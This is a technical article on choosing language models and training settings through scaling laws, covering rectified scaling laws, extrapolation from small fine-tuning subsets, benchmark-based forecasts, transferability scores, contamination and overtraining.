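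Bergsma and colleagues tested this on weight decay, predicting the shapes from models with 111 million parameters. They could choose a nearly optimal setting after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter model. Choosing whichever setting was ahead early in training worked for the larger model but not for the smaller one. The rescaled curves crossed when they compared batch sizes at a fixed weight decay. Adjusting weight decay to hold τ constant kept the batch sizes in the same order throughout training, so they could stop the runs after about 25%. These tests varied only training settings, and candidates with different data or architectures might not share a shape.

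#### Spotting a faulty run

One of Bergsma's own runs, with 1.8 billion parameters, developed a fault that caused no visible rise in the raw loss until after 90% of training, even with smoothing. By comparing the run with the curve of a healthy 500-million-parameter model, the team found that it had begun to drift at about 60%, just when they had restarted the job on different computing resources. The cause was a numerical error in the loss calculation that appeared only at certain batch sizes per device. The team fixed the error and restarted from before the drift, and the run then closely followed the healthy model's curve.

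The final loss is unknown during training, so the team picks the divisor that best aligns the run with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. The check is therefore of little use in the first half of a run. But it uses the curve of a healthy smaller run with matching settings, which was not available to the monitors in Tea Leaves.

A run can leave the reference curve without having a fault. Bergsma's larger models with 234 tokens per parameter also drifted late in training, because their loss on the training text improved more than expected while their loss on held-out text improved as expected. Only one fault has been confirmed, so nobody knows how often the method gives false alarms. Before stopping a run that leaves the reference curve, a developer should check its held-out loss and look for a recent change in software or hardware.

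## Choosing an existing pretrained model to fine-tune

A team that wants to fine-tune a released model cannot train a ladder for each candidate, because the candidates are already trained, they come from different companies, and each family has only a few sizes. The team can instead vary how much of its own data it trains on, so in this section D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and each candidate has its own curve of loss against D. The formula no longer includes the number of parameters, which is a poor guide to the choice anyway. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters on three tasks. The correlation between a model's size and its performance after fine-tuning was 0.36 on one task and negative on the other two.

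### Why the loss falls slowly at first

The three tasks were English-Chinese translation, summarizing paragraphs, and a mixture of instruction-following tasks called FLAN. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on random subsets of 200 to 1,638,400 examples, doubling the size each time. They tuned the learning rate and batch size and ran every setting three times.

On logarithmic axes, many of the curves started almost flat, became steeper and then straightened into a power law. A power law plus a constant cannot fit this shape, because its slope on those axes can only get shallower as D grows.

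The likely reason is that a pretrained model already knows something about the task. If pretraining taught it roughly as much as 10,000 examples would, the team's first 500 examples add little. Lin and colleagues therefore put an extra term in the denominator, which gives the rectified scaling law:

L(D) = E + B/(D_l + D^β)

B and β mean the same as in the Chinchilla law, and E is the loss that this model would approach with unlimited fine-tuning data. D_l, the pre-learned data size, represents what the model learned about the task in pretraining. While D^β is much smaller than D_l, the loss stays near E + B/D_l. Lin and colleagues call this the pre-power phase. Once D^β is much larger than D_l, the formula becomes the usual power law, E + B/D^β. The change happens around D = D_l^(1/β), which is 10,000 examples if D_l = 100 and β = 0.5.

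The rectified law had an average fitting error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the older law, although both have four constants. Stronger models reached the power phase with fewer examples, and harder tasks delayed it. Nearly all the models were in the power phase once their loss was below 2.2, though nobody has explained why.

### Extrapolating from small subsets

The selection algorithm, Accept then Stop, does not fit the rectified law directly. It tries to find the part of the curve that is already straight and extends that:

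- Fine-tune the candidate on the largest subset the budget allows, then on half as many examples, then on a quarter, and so on.
- After three results, fit a straight line to the logarithms of loss and subset size.
- Compare each further result with the line. If it misses by more than five times the typical residual, the run is probably in the pre-power phase, so discard it and stop.
- Extend the line to the full dataset, and choose the candidate with the lowest forecast.

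Because each subset is half the size of the one before, all the runs together take less than twice the compute of the largest run. The next table shows the published results, averaged over the three tasks. Its last column gives how much of the gap between the worst and best candidates the chosen model recovered.

| Method | Share of data in the largest run | Correlation with final performance | Gap recovered |
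|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | none | −0.03 | 51% |
| Best score before fine-tuning | none | −0.18 | 80% |
| One short fine-tuning run | 1/512 | 0.39 | 77% |
| Accept then Stop | 1/512 | 0.66 | 95% |
| One short fine-tuning run | 1/8 | 0.83 | 93% |
| Accept then Stop | 1/8 | 0.96 | 98% |

With 1/512 of the data, testing all 30 candidates takes at most about 12% of the compute of one average full fine-tuning run. But the advantage over choosing by a single short run varies by task. On translation, the short run led to an equally good model at nearly every budget, and on FLAN it worked almost as well until the subset fell below 1/64 of the data. It was clearly worse at every budget only on summarization.

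The straight line also did better than the full rectified law, which gave a correlation of 0.59 when fitted at the smallest budget. If the full dataset has 1,638,400 examples, 1/512 of it is 3,200, which allows only five subsets of 200 examples or more, very few for fitting four constants. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm still fails if every subset is in the pre-power phase.

A successor method again shows that more accurate loss predictions need not lead to much better model choices. *LENSLLM* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced D_l with a term calculated from how the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. Across 14 models and three datasets, this cut the error in predicted loss from around 0.12 to around 0.03, but the correlation between predicted and actual performance rose by only 0.02 to 0.03, to between 0.78 and 0.86.

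### A model that leads on 1,000 examples and loses on 100,000

Suppose a team has 100,000 examples and two candidates, R and S, with these invented curves:

R: L = 1.4 + 100/(100 + D^0.5)

S: L = 1.0 + 200/(100 + D^0.5)

| Examples | Loss of R | Loss of S |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.263 | 2.727 |
| 500 | 2.217 | 2.635 |
| 1,000 | 2.160 | 2.519 |
| 2,000 | 2.091 | 2.382 |
| 4,000 | 2.013 | 2.225 |
| 8,000 | 1.928 | 2.056 |
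| 100,000 | 1.640 | 1.481 |

R's loss is 0.36 nats lower than S's at 1,000 examples but 0.16 nats higher on the full dataset. The curves cross at 22,500 examples, so a team that only compared losses would need more than a fifth of its data to see that S has the lower loss. Successive halving with small early subsets would eliminate S in the first round.

Extrapolation reveals the reversal sooner, but only if the line is fitted to the right points. The next table shows the results of fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes to three subsets at a time and extending it.

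| Subsets used | Forecast for R | Forecast for S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250, 500 and 1,000 | 1.85 | 1.94 | R |
| 500, 1,000 and 2,000 | 1.77 | 1.80 | R |
| 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 | 1.71 | 1.67 | S |
| 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 | 1.66 | 1.57 | S |

Adding the run on 4,000 examples changes the choice to S, but not reliably. If each measured loss has random noise of 0.5%, the team would pick S about 79% of the time. Adding the run on 8,000 examples raises this to 99%. For each candidate, the runs on 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples together take 14% of the compute of one full fine-tuning run. Repeating the runs on 250 and 500 examples would take much less compute, but it would make the forecast more precise without correcting its error.

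AI agents can also choose experiments poorly when fitting scaling laws. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight agent systems a priced list of past experiments, from which they could buy results to fit a scaling law. With all the results provided, the systems' median share of variance explained on larger hidden runs was 0.72 to 0.75. When they had to choose and pay, it fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. The agents favored cheap experiments, which can make it impossible to tell rival laws apart. When the law was held fixed, spreading purchases over the whole price range of each series worked better than buying the cheapest experiments in every series. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, typically spent only 4% of the cost of the full list, so low spending was not in itself the problem.

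### Which tasks scale cleanly

In an earlier study, *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) varied model size instead of the amount of fine-tuning data. They pretrained small models similar to BERT, an early language model used mainly for classification, and fine-tuned them on nine tasks with five runs per size. They then fitted a power law to each task's error and forecast the result for a model with 85 million parameters.

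| Task | Training examples | Variance explained by the power law | Forecast score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (finding answers in a passage) | 87,599 | 0.998 | 0.893 | 0.880 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 98,175 | 0.971 | 0.769 | 0.790 |
| RACE (school reading tests) | 87,866 | 0.916 | 0.561 | 0.618 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 8,551 | 0.845 | 0.305 | 0.369 |
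| MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) | 3,668 | 0.763 | 0.800 | 0.841 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 9,427 | 0.749 | 0.708 | 0.715 |

Four of the nine tasks followed a power law closely. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that tasks do so when they resemble the pretraining objective and have plenty of training data. All three tasks with fewer than 10,000 examples fitted poorly. Tuning also mattered, since using the large model's settings at every size lowered the variance explained on SQuAD 1.1 to 0.83 and made the curve too steep.

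They also used the curves to choose between two pretraining methods and found the choice reliable only where the law explained over 95% of the variance. That threshold is a rough guide at best, because BoolQ had the worst fit but a closer forecast than MNLI.

### Forecasts from published benchmark scores

Hundreds of models have public benchmark scores, and a team can use these to build a scaling law without training any models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. They used principal component analysis to find a few weighted averages of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first average, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasizes mathematics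 and code, and a third that mainly measures programming, brought the total to about 97%.

Within a family, each ability measure S rises in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute:

S = θ·log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some families turn compute into ability more efficiently. A sigmoid of a weighted sum of the measures then predicts the score on a harder task, with the same weights for every family.

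The fitted lines allow comparisons across families. If x is the base-10 logarithm of compute in units of 10^21 FLOPs, general ability is 0.52x − 0.92 for Llama 2 and 0.29x − 0.44 for Falcon. A Falcon model trained with 10^24 FLOPs therefore has an ability of 0.43, which Llama 2 reaches with about 4 × 10^23 FLOPs.

Ruan and colleagues used such laws to predict abilities that seem to appear suddenly, fitting the laws only to models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also predicted how much prompting techniques such as step-by-step reasoning help larger models. Evaluating 10 to 20 well-chosen models was enough to reproduce the main results. The main limitation for a team choosing a model to fine-tune is that these laws predict how a model performs when prompted, and fine-tuning can change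 how models rank.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied about 7,000 models that others had already fine-tuned or otherwise trained further. They fitted a sigmoid in the logarithm of pretraining compute to estimate the score that 98% of models with a given compute fall below. At 10^24 FLOPs, the estimated score is 83% on IFEval (which tests following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

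Boundaries fitted to models from one period usually held for models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was mathematics. The estimated boundary on MATH for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while the boundary on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%. A model of that size trained on 13 trillion tokens uses about 10^24 FLOPs, so the 54% figure, which pools all periods, is clearly out of date.

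The boundary can rule out candidates that are unlikely to reach a target score, but it can't rank those that remain. Pretrained models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. Fine-tuning will therefore probably help less on a task that depends mainly on knowledge, so the candidate's pretraining compute deserves more weight in the choice.

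### Current scores, perplexity and feature scores

The simplest method is to pick the model with the best score on a similar benchmark. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested how well this carries over by comparing the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. The average was 0.52 for the models as released, so two benchmarks disagreed about roughly one pair in four. After the team fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training data, the average rose to 0.76, which means disagreement about roughly one pair in eight.

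Fine-tuning the candidates on a public benchmark close to the task is therefore a better guide than their published scores, and it is useful when the team has little data of its own. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) used reinforcement learning to obtain similar agreement, with one training example and the benchmark's own questions instead of a training set.

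Researchers disagree about whether a base model's perplexity, which can be measured in one pass over some text, predicts its performance after fine-tuning. It did in the train-before-test experiments. But in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared pairs drawn from 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model, and the variant with lower perplexity was better after fine-tuning only 33% to 38% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

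Much of the difference probably comes from the candidates being compared. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so perplexity could separate strong models from weak ones. The 50 variants were all the same size but had different training objectives, some of which teach a model to fill gaps in text instead of predicting the next token. Perplexity measured on filled gaps identified the better model in 61% to 70% of pairs, and scores on question answering with a few examples in the prompt did so in 70% to 77%. For a shortlist of similar-sized models, these prompted scores are therefore a better guide than ordinary perplexity, though they still picked the wrong model in 23% to 30% of pairs.

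Transferability scores use a model's features, the internal numbers it computes for each example. The team runs its labeled examples through each candidate once and calculates how well the features separate the labels, with no fine-tuning. Several such scores are in use:

- LEEP tabulates how often each of the team's labels occurs with each class the model originally learned to predict, then measures how well this table predicts the labels. *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) describes a version for models without such classes, which groups the features into clusters instead.
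- LogME fits a linear model from features to labels and calculates how probable the labels are, averaged over all plausible weights. The averaging penalizes features that fit only by chance.
- GBC represents each label's features as a bell-shaped cloud and measures how much the clouds overlap. Less overlap suggests that fine-tuning will work better, according to *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026).

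The accuracy of these scores varies widely. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) tested them on classifying the stages of operations from video. LogME's ranking of the models had a Kendall's tau of about 0.83 with the results of fine-tuning on both datasets. TransRate had a tau of about −0.19, so it tended to prefer the worse models. Lin and colleagues did not use such scores for language models because most require a fixed set of labels, whereas a summary or translation can be correct in many ways. A team building a classifier can use these scores to shorten a long list of models before starting short fine-tuning runs.

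### Hazards of models trained by others

A released model may have trained on the benchmark questions themselves or on many similar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that pretraining on task-related data is legitimate, unlike pretraining on leaked test questions, but can still make one model family seem better than another. Outsiders usually can't check for either. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data. Statistical tests on scores are a weak substitute for this information. The prescriptive-scaling team looked for unusually high scores on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition among models released after it. They found no clear sign of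 contamination in 90 results but could not rule out a modest effect.

A candidate model may have memorized test examples that were public before its release. It will then have a low loss with little or no fine-tuning, which looks just like a large pre-learned data size. Private test examples written after the candidates' release avoid most of this problem.

Fine-tuning results also vary with the random seed and, when the training subset is small, with which examples it contains. Small test sets can add more noise. MRPC's has 408 examples, which gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points at 84% accuracy. These studies commonly use three to five runs per setting. As in pretraining, candidates should be trained on the same subsets and tested on the same examples.

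#### Models that have trained for too long

A model with more pretraining can be worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse on instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2% worse on several general benchmarks. It was no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining, even though the team tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint.

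The proposed explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its parameters. Adding random noise of a fixed size did more damage the longer the model had trained. Eventually this extra damage outweighs the gain from more pretraining. The OLMo checkpoints came from one run, so their learning rates also differed, but the effect persisted in models of 15 million to 90 million parameters whose learning rates had all decayed to zero.

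The evidence does not justify avoiding every heavily trained model. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger models may not have reached the point where the decline starts.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the problem to learning rate decay during pretraining, which leaves the model where the loss surface curves more sharply. A fine-tuning step of a given size then disrupts more of what the model learned in pretraining. In four models with about 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning at a lower learning rate preserved more of the models' general ability at the same loss on the fine-tuning data.

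A team that cares only about its own task will see any such harm in its fine-tuning curves. If the model must also keep its general abilities, the team should measure them after each trial and include low learning rates in the search. A checkpoint from before the final learning-rate decay is also worth adding as a candidate if the developer has published one.
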